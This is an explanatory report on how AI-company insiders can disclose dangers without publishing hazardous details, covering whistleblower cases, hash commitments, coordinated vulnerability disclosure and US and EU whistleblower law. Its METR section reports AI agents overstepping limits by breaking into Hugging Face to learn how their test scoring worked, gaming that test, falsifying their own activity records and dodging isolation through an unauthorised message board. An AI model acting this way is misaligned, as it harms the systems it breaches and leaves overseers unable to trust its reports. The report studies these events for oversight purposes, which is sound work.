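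Besides methods, the sources, or Axios, left out which models and tests were involved and what "impossible to contain" means. The phrase could mean that a model escaped from an isolated computer network once in a thousand attempts, or every time. A failure rate and a rough description of the test would have helped readers tell these cases apart, and would have helped an attacker very little. There may have been a good reason to omit them, since a detail known to only a few employees could identify the source.

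OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute that the models are hard to control. This lends the report some support, though companies often avoid discussing unreleased products. By early December, too little time had passed to see whether the article had changed anything.

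### Leopold Aschenbrenner's planning document

OpenAI fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, one person told Woo and Palazzolo (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for keeping future superintelligent systems under control. Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

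Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or most important technical secrets. After a serious security incident, he gave the memo to board members, and OpenAI reprimanded him for it. As *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a June 2024 essay, summarises his account, OpenAI then went on a "fishing expedition" for a reason to dismiss him.

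The alleged leak concerned a different document, which contained ideas for preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. He said he had first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. He also said that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because the company had already announced a similar timetable.

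If this is accurate, he handled the two documents according to how dangerous they were. The security memo could have helped a thief, so he shared it only with colleagues, managers and the board. In public he gave only his verdict on OpenAI's security, without describing its weaknesses. He shared the much less hazardous planning document more widely. But *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* cautions that this is only his own account, and nobody has published either document.

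More than a week after the interview, OpenAI had not replied. In July 2024 it told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. The same article revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, which the company had not announced. News of the breach gave outsiders some reason to take his security concerns seriously, but it did not explain why OpenAI had fired him.

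### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A similar dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

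The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI replied on X the next day. The table draws on the letter by Korbak and colleagues and on three news reports: Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

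| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A thorough investigation found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled sensitive information | OpenAI told Korbak, aloud but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR; it told Wang that the reason was her access to an executive's email |
| Whether the rules were clear | They broke "clear policies" | OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way |
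| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the investigation | Their jobs required it, and Balesni had the support of senior staff |
| Handling of sensitive material | They mishandled it outside company procedures; OpenAI has not said what it was | Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything; Wang opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
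| Whether safety was the issue | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |

Balesni's claim is the most relevant to careful disclosure. He could hardly have worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable without telling them something about OpenAI's position. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". The letter does not describe the materials, what he removed from them or who received them, so outsiders cannot judge how well he removed the sensitive details.

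Both sides could be telling the truth about Balesni. A researcher can remove everything that would help someone build a dangerous model and still share something that company policy treats as confidential. The same is true of Aschenbrenner's planning document. In each case, the person who shared the material decided what was sensitive, and the company later disagreed or may have disagreed. A second reader inside the company with the authority to approve the edited version would have protected both the information and the researcher.

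The dispute about the rules would be easier to settle, because OpenAI could publish the policies that applied in the summer of 2026 without revealing what anyone had shared. Wang's case is different because she says the reason OpenAI gave her was about reading an email rather than sharing information.

When the three did address the public in the letter, they left information out. Korbak had helped investigate why reasoning had become less readable in Astra and related models, so he probably knew details that other developers would have wanted. The letter says only that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, and urges companies to avoid anything that would make this worse. The wording was careful but added little to what OpenAI had already published about Astra.

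It is too early to say what the dismissals changed. The three wanted OpenAI to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups. They say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, which is plausible, but so far the evidence comes mainly from the three themselves.

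### Did more specific disclosures work better?

The size of a warning's audience had little to do with how specific the warning was. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and about 6 million people saw the post. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. All three warnings were general, and paddo thinks Coxon's spread further because his colleagues publicly agreed with him. The timing probably helped too, since he resigned less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in. He also had press coverage from the start, as the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his posts appeared.

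More specific claims seem to have drawn more specific answers. After Vox published OpenAI's exit paperwork, the company changed the terms. After The Information named Astra's technique, OpenAI's chief scientist replied within hours with a technical comparison. The companies answered Coxon and the Axios report mostly with statements about their general approach. Amodei's essay is an exception, because he called for an industry-wide change after a warning that contained no documents. OpenAI might also have changed its exit terms quickly just because canceling a contract clause is much easier than slowing down AI development.

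Credibility came from more than detail. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, and Hubinger and Marks risked their reputations by agreeing with him in public. This doesn't make a forecast more accurate, but it made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing. The anonymous sources in the Axios report could not show that they had made a similar sacrifice or taken a similar risk, so they had to rely on their numbers.

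Vague statements may also be safer for the speaker. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development. OpenAI evidently did not fire them all, but it did fire Aschenbrenner, and later the other three, after accusing them of mishandling particular information. If staff conclude that vagueness is safer, they will give the public more general warnings and less evidence. A vague warning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker is withholding a dangerous secret. The speaker may be protecting a job, or may not know anything more specific.

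These patterns are based on a handful of cases from two and a half years, nearly all of them at OpenAI or Anthropic. The cases also influenced one another, since the Axios report appeared after Coxon had made the subject famous. And they include only disclosures that became public. There may be no record of an employee privately persuading a board or regulator to delay a dangerous model, or of a leak that no journalist thought worth printing.

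None of these insiders gave the public a specific test result that an independent expert had confirmed, so their cases provide no evidence of how well such a disclosure would work. The closest example is METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which METR wrote at OpenAI's invitation. It contained far more detail than any of the warnings.

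## How can a claim be checked if its dangerous part stays private?

In August 2026 three outside researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, based on records the public has never seen. Readers can't repeat their work, but they can find out what the three saw and where they had doubts. Other methods let readers do some of the checking themselves. An insider can publish a test result without the test, commit in advance to the contents of a secret file, or hold back the details of a flaw until someone has repaired it. With all of these methods, readers still have to take something on trust.

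### Expert readers

The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis.

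They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the software scoring their test worked. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own activity records. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access six weeks before METR published these findings.

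The investigators nearly had to publish using only a small part of the evidence. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this was enough, they later drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to match them to agents in the transcripts. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

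OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could inspect. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a particular agent. They discovered only on this last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying records.

An expert can therefore assess every page correctly and still have a poor understanding of the whole. The investigators could measure what was missing only because they had two separate records of the same events, the messages and the transcripts. An expert who receives a folder from a lone insider will often have nothing to compare it with. Similarly, the physicists who vouched for Vanunu could judge his photographs but could not count the warheads.

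The investigators also could not read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes took a long time to notice the agents' mistakes. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR saw no sign that its AI assistants had lied about what they read, but said it might not have noticed if they had.

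OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded several matters the public might care about more:

- the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May
- their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- whether they had behaved like this elsewhere, and how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes were any good

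According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation would look for root causes, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except a broad description of the investigation's scope and terms. When METR marked a cut and explained it, the reason was usually intellectual property, not danger. The cuts included details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved in the attack. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotes in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR itself left out some search terms because they named outside companies that nobody had publicly connected with the incident.

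The first page of METR's report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. Such a statement takes almost no effort to include and lets readers know whether the gaps matter, but it is only as reliable as the people making it. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it admits that not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

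Review by a company's own staff is a weaker version of the same method, because the reviewers work for the company whose claims they are checking, even if they read as carefully as METR did. Anthropic published a risk report that covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. It removed some text that might help people misuse AI and some that was commercially sensitive, and showed the removed text to an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team.

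METR also had the company's consent. An insider who approaches an expert alone can't arrange interviews with colleagues or fill gaps in the data, and the law limits which experts the insider may approach. The expert may still be able to confirm that a document looks genuine and supports the claim, which most readers couldn't do.

### Summary results

If an insider publishes a test's score, comparison group and design, readers can check more of the claim themselves, even if the questions and the model's answers stay private. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model helps beginners with a dangerous laboratory task. It gives the model to 40 volunteers and gives another 40 only a search engine. The table shows how much a reader could infer as the insider discloses each additional fact. All the numbers are invented.

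| What the insider adds | What a reader can now infer |
|---|---|
| "The model gives dangerous help" | The insider believes this |
| 22 of the 40 people with the model completed the task | Over half succeeded, but perhaps they would have done so anyway |
| 8 of the 40 people with a search engine completed it | The people with the model did better by 35 percentage points |
| The company assigned people to the groups at random, and the graders did not know who was in which | The model is the likely cause of the difference |
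| The company ran only this trial and fixed the scoring rules beforehand | Nobody picked the most alarming of several results |

The reader can also estimate how much of the gap could be due to luck. The success rates are 0.55 and 0.20, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45/40 + 0.20 × 0.80/40), or about 0.10. A margin of roughly two standard errors either way gives a range of 15 to 55 percentage points, so the model almost certainly helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain. With only 20 people in each group, the same success rates would give a range of about 7 to 63 points.

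None of this tells a stranger how to do the task, but it also doesn't show whether the task was a realistic step towards a weapon or a classroom exercise. The insider could partly address that by saying, for example, how long a trained biologist usually needs for the task. But a reader can check only the arithmetic. The trial in this example is invented, and a dishonest insider could invent one too.

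Companies already run similar trials. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes two biology "uplift trials", which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

A summary can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that human experts had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the published results a "highlight reel" because Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms is much less useful, and less dangerous, than one that is nearly always right.

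The missing number was not hazardous, and Anthropic later published a similar one. Anthropic (2026) reported on a public dashboard that by 2 November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic hired those firms, and they had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidate findings. Still, publishing the figure addresses much of the objection without describing any unrepaired flaw.

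An average can also hide how the successes were distributed. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview took full control of the target program in 72.4% of attempts. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, which is very hostile to Anthropic, points out that the rate fell to 4.4% once the two most exploitable bugs were removed. The drop suggests that the 72.4% figure is a poor guide to how the model would do against a program without such easy targets, though it doesn't make the model harmless, since an attacker may need only one bug that works. The post took the lower figure from Anthropic's own system card, and an insider who publishes a score should likewise say whether a few items account for most of it.

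### Hash commitments

An insider may want to prove later that a document existed on a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. A hash commitment can do this without revealing the document. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code or find two files with the same code.

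Suppose the document, *d*, is one line: "The model scored 71 out of 100." The insider generates a long random string, *r*, joins it to the document and calculates

*c* = H(*r* + *d*)

where H is the hash function and + means joining end to end. The insider publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *d* secret. Months later the insider publishes both, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result is *c*, the document is the one the insider had when *c* appeared.

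The random string stops people from guessing the secret. Without it, a reader who suspected that the document gave a score could hash all 101 versions of the sentence, with scores from 0 to 100, and find the one whose code matched in well under a second. A random string of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

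The insider can also commit to each page separately, using a different random string for each. The codes in this example are invented and shortened.

| Page | Contents | Published in March | Published in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test score | 7c1e… | The page and its random string |
| 2 | The procedure that drew out the dangerous answers | a94b… | Nothing more |
| 3 | The email approving release | 03d8… | The page and its random string |

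In June, readers can check pages 1 and 3 against the March codes. They can also see that the insider has withheld page 2. If the insider had used the same string for every page, publishing page 1 would have revealed it, and readers could have tested guesses about page 2 against its code.

The method shows only that the file existed by the time the code was published. It does not show that the file is genuine or its contents true, because even a forged email produces a valid code. An insider could also cheat by publishing a code for each of the 101 possible scores and later opening the most convenient one, so readers need to know about all the commitments the insider has made. If the insider loses the file or the random string, the code is useless.

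Anthropic used this method in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company's researchers could not describe them. The researchers acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of reports and working attacks for flaws in web browsers, operating systems and other software. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

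Carlini and colleagues describe each code simply as the hash of a particular document. A random string matters less for a long technical report than for a one-line score, because nobody is likely to guess the report word for word. They acknowledge in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

Anthropic has since expanded this into a public ledger with 7,349 entries as of 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each code covers a record with fixed fields, including the software project, a description of the flaw and the severity ratings. The record includes a hash of the program that demonstrates the attack, but not the program itself, so Anthropic can publish the record for checking without publishing the attack. Anthropic also keeps withdrawn entries listed, which makes it harder to commit to many claims and quietly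 drop the ones that fail.

The dates on the ledger are less reliable than they look. Anthropic says they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. To prove a date to a sceptic, someone has to put the hash where they can't later change it, such as in a printed newspaper or an archive that somebody else runs.

A procedure for making a pathogen should never be published, so the public will never be able to open a commitment to it. An expert who had examined the file could still use the commitment to confirm that the published code was produced from that file.

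### Delayed detail

Security researchers face a similar problem whenever they find a flaw, and their usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells the people who can fix the flaw, agrees a publication date with them, and publishes the full details once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. The public can then check the whole of the original claim. The deadline is needed because an organisation under no pressure may not fix the flaw.

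Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, show how hard it can be to keep a secret until the agreed date. The security firm Calif found the problem on 11 August 2026 while working on an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, found it independently in the following weeks. Together with PHP's maintainers, they planned to release a fix on 22 October, but leaks forced them to release it early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

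On 20 October someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on Hacker News, a technology forum. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the poster also named the affected versions and said an attacker could take over a server. The poster later said they had not known about any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

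Readers learned where to look and that the search would be worthwhile, even though the post contained no method. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, said that "immediately people everywhere began their own vuln hunting". The maintainers brought the release forward by a day.

Even that was not soon enough to keep the details private. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Then Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it more than six hours early. Anyone could now compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, while most users were still waiting for the fix. TechTarget reports that Chainguard's chief executive did not dispute the timing but objected to what the PHP Foundation said about it.

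Some attackers did not need these leaks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes this finding to Amazon's records. Either somebody had found the flaws independently, as three teams already had, or information about them had spread privately.

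A private warning without a deadline can achieve very little. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the bug two years earlier.

The harm is still in dispute. Britain took more than 30 government services offline as a precaution. Arghire reported mass activity soon after the fix came out, but such activity can include many failed attempts. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) still asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

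The weeks of secrecy were still useful. The maintainers had already prepared a fix, so they could release it the day after the forum post. If Calif had published everything in August, attackers would have had the details before anyone had a fix.

Such secrets will probably become harder to keep. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the case to an earlier flaw in the internet's address system, which also required many organisations to coordinate. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to search the same widely used code. If three teams can find the same flaw within weeks, a fourth may find it before the agreed date and have no reason to wait.

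A deadline also doesn't guarantee a fix. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, but some maintainers will still have no fix when the details come out.

An AI insider could use this approach to report a way past a model's safeguards or a fault in a monitor. It works badly for a dangerous training technique, because there is nothing to patch and the company that would receive the private warning may be the one using the technique.

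### A warning without its method

Governments sometimes tell the public to act on a discovery they won't describe. In early December 2026, American officials urged a faster switch away from some current cryptography because of unpublished discoveries.

Organisations could act on this warning without knowing the method, because the advice was the same however the attack worked, but they could not judge for themselves how urgent the threat was. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had described mathematical weaknesses that Claude had found in cryptographic algorithms, and other cryptographers could examine the reasoning.

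The December warning relied on the US government's standing. The government had access to experts and would lose credibility if it raised a false alarm. An anonymous employee would have found it much harder to persuade anyone of the same thing. The warning also alerted hostile governments that there was something to find, and the PHP case suggests that some of them then started looking. Officials may have judged that the most capable governments were already looking and that a slow switch was the greater danger.

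### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove some of the need for trust. It lets someone show that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour. Ben hides them behind his back, secretly swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Ben is convinced without learning which ball is which colour.

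Zero-knowledge proofs can prove statements about computer files and programs without revealing their contents. Combined with a hash commitment, such a proof could show that a hidden file contains a score above a stated threshold. A more ambitious proof could show that the model whose weights match a published hash achieved a certain score on a hidden test. That would rule out an invented result, which neither a summary nor a hash can do.

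Proving that a large model produced a given answer currently takes far more computing than producing the answer, which is a serious obstacle. Someone also has to run the proof on the actual weights, so in practice the company would have to cooperate. And a proof covers only what a computer can calculate. It can show that a model gave a particular hidden answer and that a grading program marked it as dangerous, but a biologist would still have to read the answer to say whether the program was right.

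## Who can be given the parts that should not be published?

American law protects insiders who give evidence to certain officials, but mostly doesn't protect them if they give it to an evaluator or a journalist. A good recipient must also be able to keep the withheld material safe, understand it and act on it.

### Haugen's split release

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave different recipients different versions of her evidence in 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, received tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers gave Congress a redacted set, and a group of news organisations worked from that version. The redactions mainly protected personal details, such as the names of junior staff, so reporters could still read Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

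The split was imperfect because the Wall Street Journal had obtained documents from Haugen earlier and began publishing stories about them in September, weeks before the wider group did. The SEC was also an odd choice to judge research on teenagers, though it was the right body for her legal claim that Facebook had misled investors.

An AI insider could divide evidence in the same way, giving the procedure that a model produced to an official and the test score to everyone else. The stakes would be higher, because a leaked procedure could harm many people rather than the one person harmed by a leaked name. Haugen's case still influences lawmakers. As a film about her opened in October 2026, three members of Congress proposed protecting whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan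 Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

### Which disclosures the law protects

The table shows the main laws that might protect an AI insider as of December 2026, along with one bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Is going to the press protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, managers and some colleagues | No |
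| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Employees in general | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, public inquiries, managers and some colleagues | No |
| Labor Law 740 (New York) | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies and supervisors | No |
| Trade-secret immunity (federal) | Any individual | A trade secret, to report a suspected breach of the law | Officials and lawyers in confidence, or a court under seal | No |
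| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees | A substantial and specific danger, a security weakness or a breach of the law | Officials and managers | No |
| Whistleblower directive (EU) | People who learn of a breach through their work | A breach of EU law in certain fields, including AI | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies | Sometimes |

### California

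Of the American laws, only SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written for AI companies, and it protects few of their staff. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) limits covered employees to those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably would not have qualified.

The danger must be extreme too. It has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to it in one of these ways:

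- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

When the bill was a draft, LawAI gave the example of a model that offers excellent guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. The final list doesn't cover that either. The law also excludes dangerous information in a model's output if people can already find it in much the same form elsewhere.

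For most staff, SB 53 matters more because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks a safety promise in its framework therefore breaks the law, and Labor Code 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation to a government agency.

Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that scores above a certain threshold, and the company releases one anyway. A pretraining researcher who learns of this is protected if they report it to the Attorney General. If the framework contains no such promise, SB 53 may still protect a colleague on the risk team who reports the danger, but it probably doesn't protect the pretraining researcher.

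SB 53 covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its framework rules apply only to those whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. A company that built a dangerous model with less computing would be outside the law.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denied any connection, and an outsider can hardly tell who is right. Under SB 53, a covered employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

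The Attorney General's office can keep a report reasonably private. Employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office may share them with the legislature, the governor or other agencies after weighing the risks to public safety and security. But SB 53 does not require the office to employ anyone who understands AI. The law's main penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and it gives no official the power to stop a model's release.

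### Trade secrets

Under federal law, people can disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer without being sued or prosecuted under trade-secret law, if they do so "solely" to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, according to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, according to GovInfo. An employee protected from a trade-secret lawsuit can still lose their job for revealing the secret.

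However, in the version on FindLaw, Labor Code 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A company might therefore be unable to sue a researcher for describing a training technique to the Attorney General but still be free to dismiss them. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so the risk team again has better protection than its colleagues.

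SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law, but the federal immunity requires a suspected violation. If such a report contained a trade secret, the company might try to sue. A court might treat the lawsuit as illegal retaliation, but neither law settles the question. The simplest way for the employee to avoid this risk is to leave the technique out of the report if the official doesn't need it.

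The immunity also covers only disclosure. It does not excuse breaking into a system to get the material, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes.

### SB 53's rule on redaction

SB 53 also has a rule for redacting published documents, and insiders could adopt it. A developer may redact its safety framework or its report on a new model to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

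A company that writes "we removed two paragraphs on how testers obtained the answers, because the method still works" tells readers much more than one that leaves an unexplained black box. Readers can tell whether the company is claiming that the missing text is dangerous or that it is commercially valuable. The rule doesn't specify who may later inspect the full text, but an investigator who asks for it within five years should find that it still exists. The rule binds only companies, so an insider who redacts a document this way gains no legal protection.

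### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so insiders in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Law 740. That law is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers a substantial and specific danger to the public however the danger arises, and so could include the explosives example. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends this wording as a model for laws on AI.

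The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection to the whole country. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases it with safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the results in public. When they wrote, it was doubtful that an employee fired for telling the government would have had any legal remedy. SB 53 has since filled part of this gap in California. The federal bill would fill more of it and stop companies from using contracts to take the protection away.

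Even this bill would not protect anyone who went to the media or a watchdog group, and it probably would not protect anyone who reported a highly speculative fear. It would not have covered Coxon's posts if it had been law in September 2026.

Ganz and Koch favour much stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, but they do not recommend extending it to public disclosure. They call such an extension "unprecedented in the US", which is too strong, because federal employees already have some protection when they talk to the press, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights. Private-sector employees rarely have similar protection.

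One argument for the American approach is safety. LawAI warns that an overly broad law could protect people who publish details that help others reproduce a dangerous capability. But lawmakers could address that risk more narrowly by protecting an insider who tells a newspaper that a model failed a test and excluding one who publishes such details.

### Going public in Europe

The EU's rules come closer to this. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously, and officials can reply through it. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach.

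The directive protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, that they would face retaliation for reporting to the authority, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

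Whoever discloses the information must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. A test result could meet this condition, but a working procedure for making a toxin almost certainly could not, because readers can learn that a company ignored the result without seeing the procedure.

The AI Office has stronger powers than California's Attorney General under SB 53. It can demand documents, test a model itself, ask a developer to withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. An employee in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but should not count on an American court to enforce the directive if the company then fired them.

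### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators often understand the evidence better than officials do, but none of the American laws in the table names private evaluators as recipients. METR could read OpenAI's records because OpenAI had invited it. An employee who sent METR the same files on their own initiative would be relying on the company not to punish them. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed still disagree with the company about what their jobs allowed them to share.

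A government evaluator avoids part of this problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to its parent agency, NIST (2026), developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. An insider might therefore be able to tell CAISI which ability to test without handing over any of the model's dangerous answers. CAISI could then produce its own evidence on equipment built for classified information. It cannot give companies orders, but it can share its findings with other agencies.

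The White House accord of 29 September 2026 may create another group of well-informed outsiders. Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to receive the reports.

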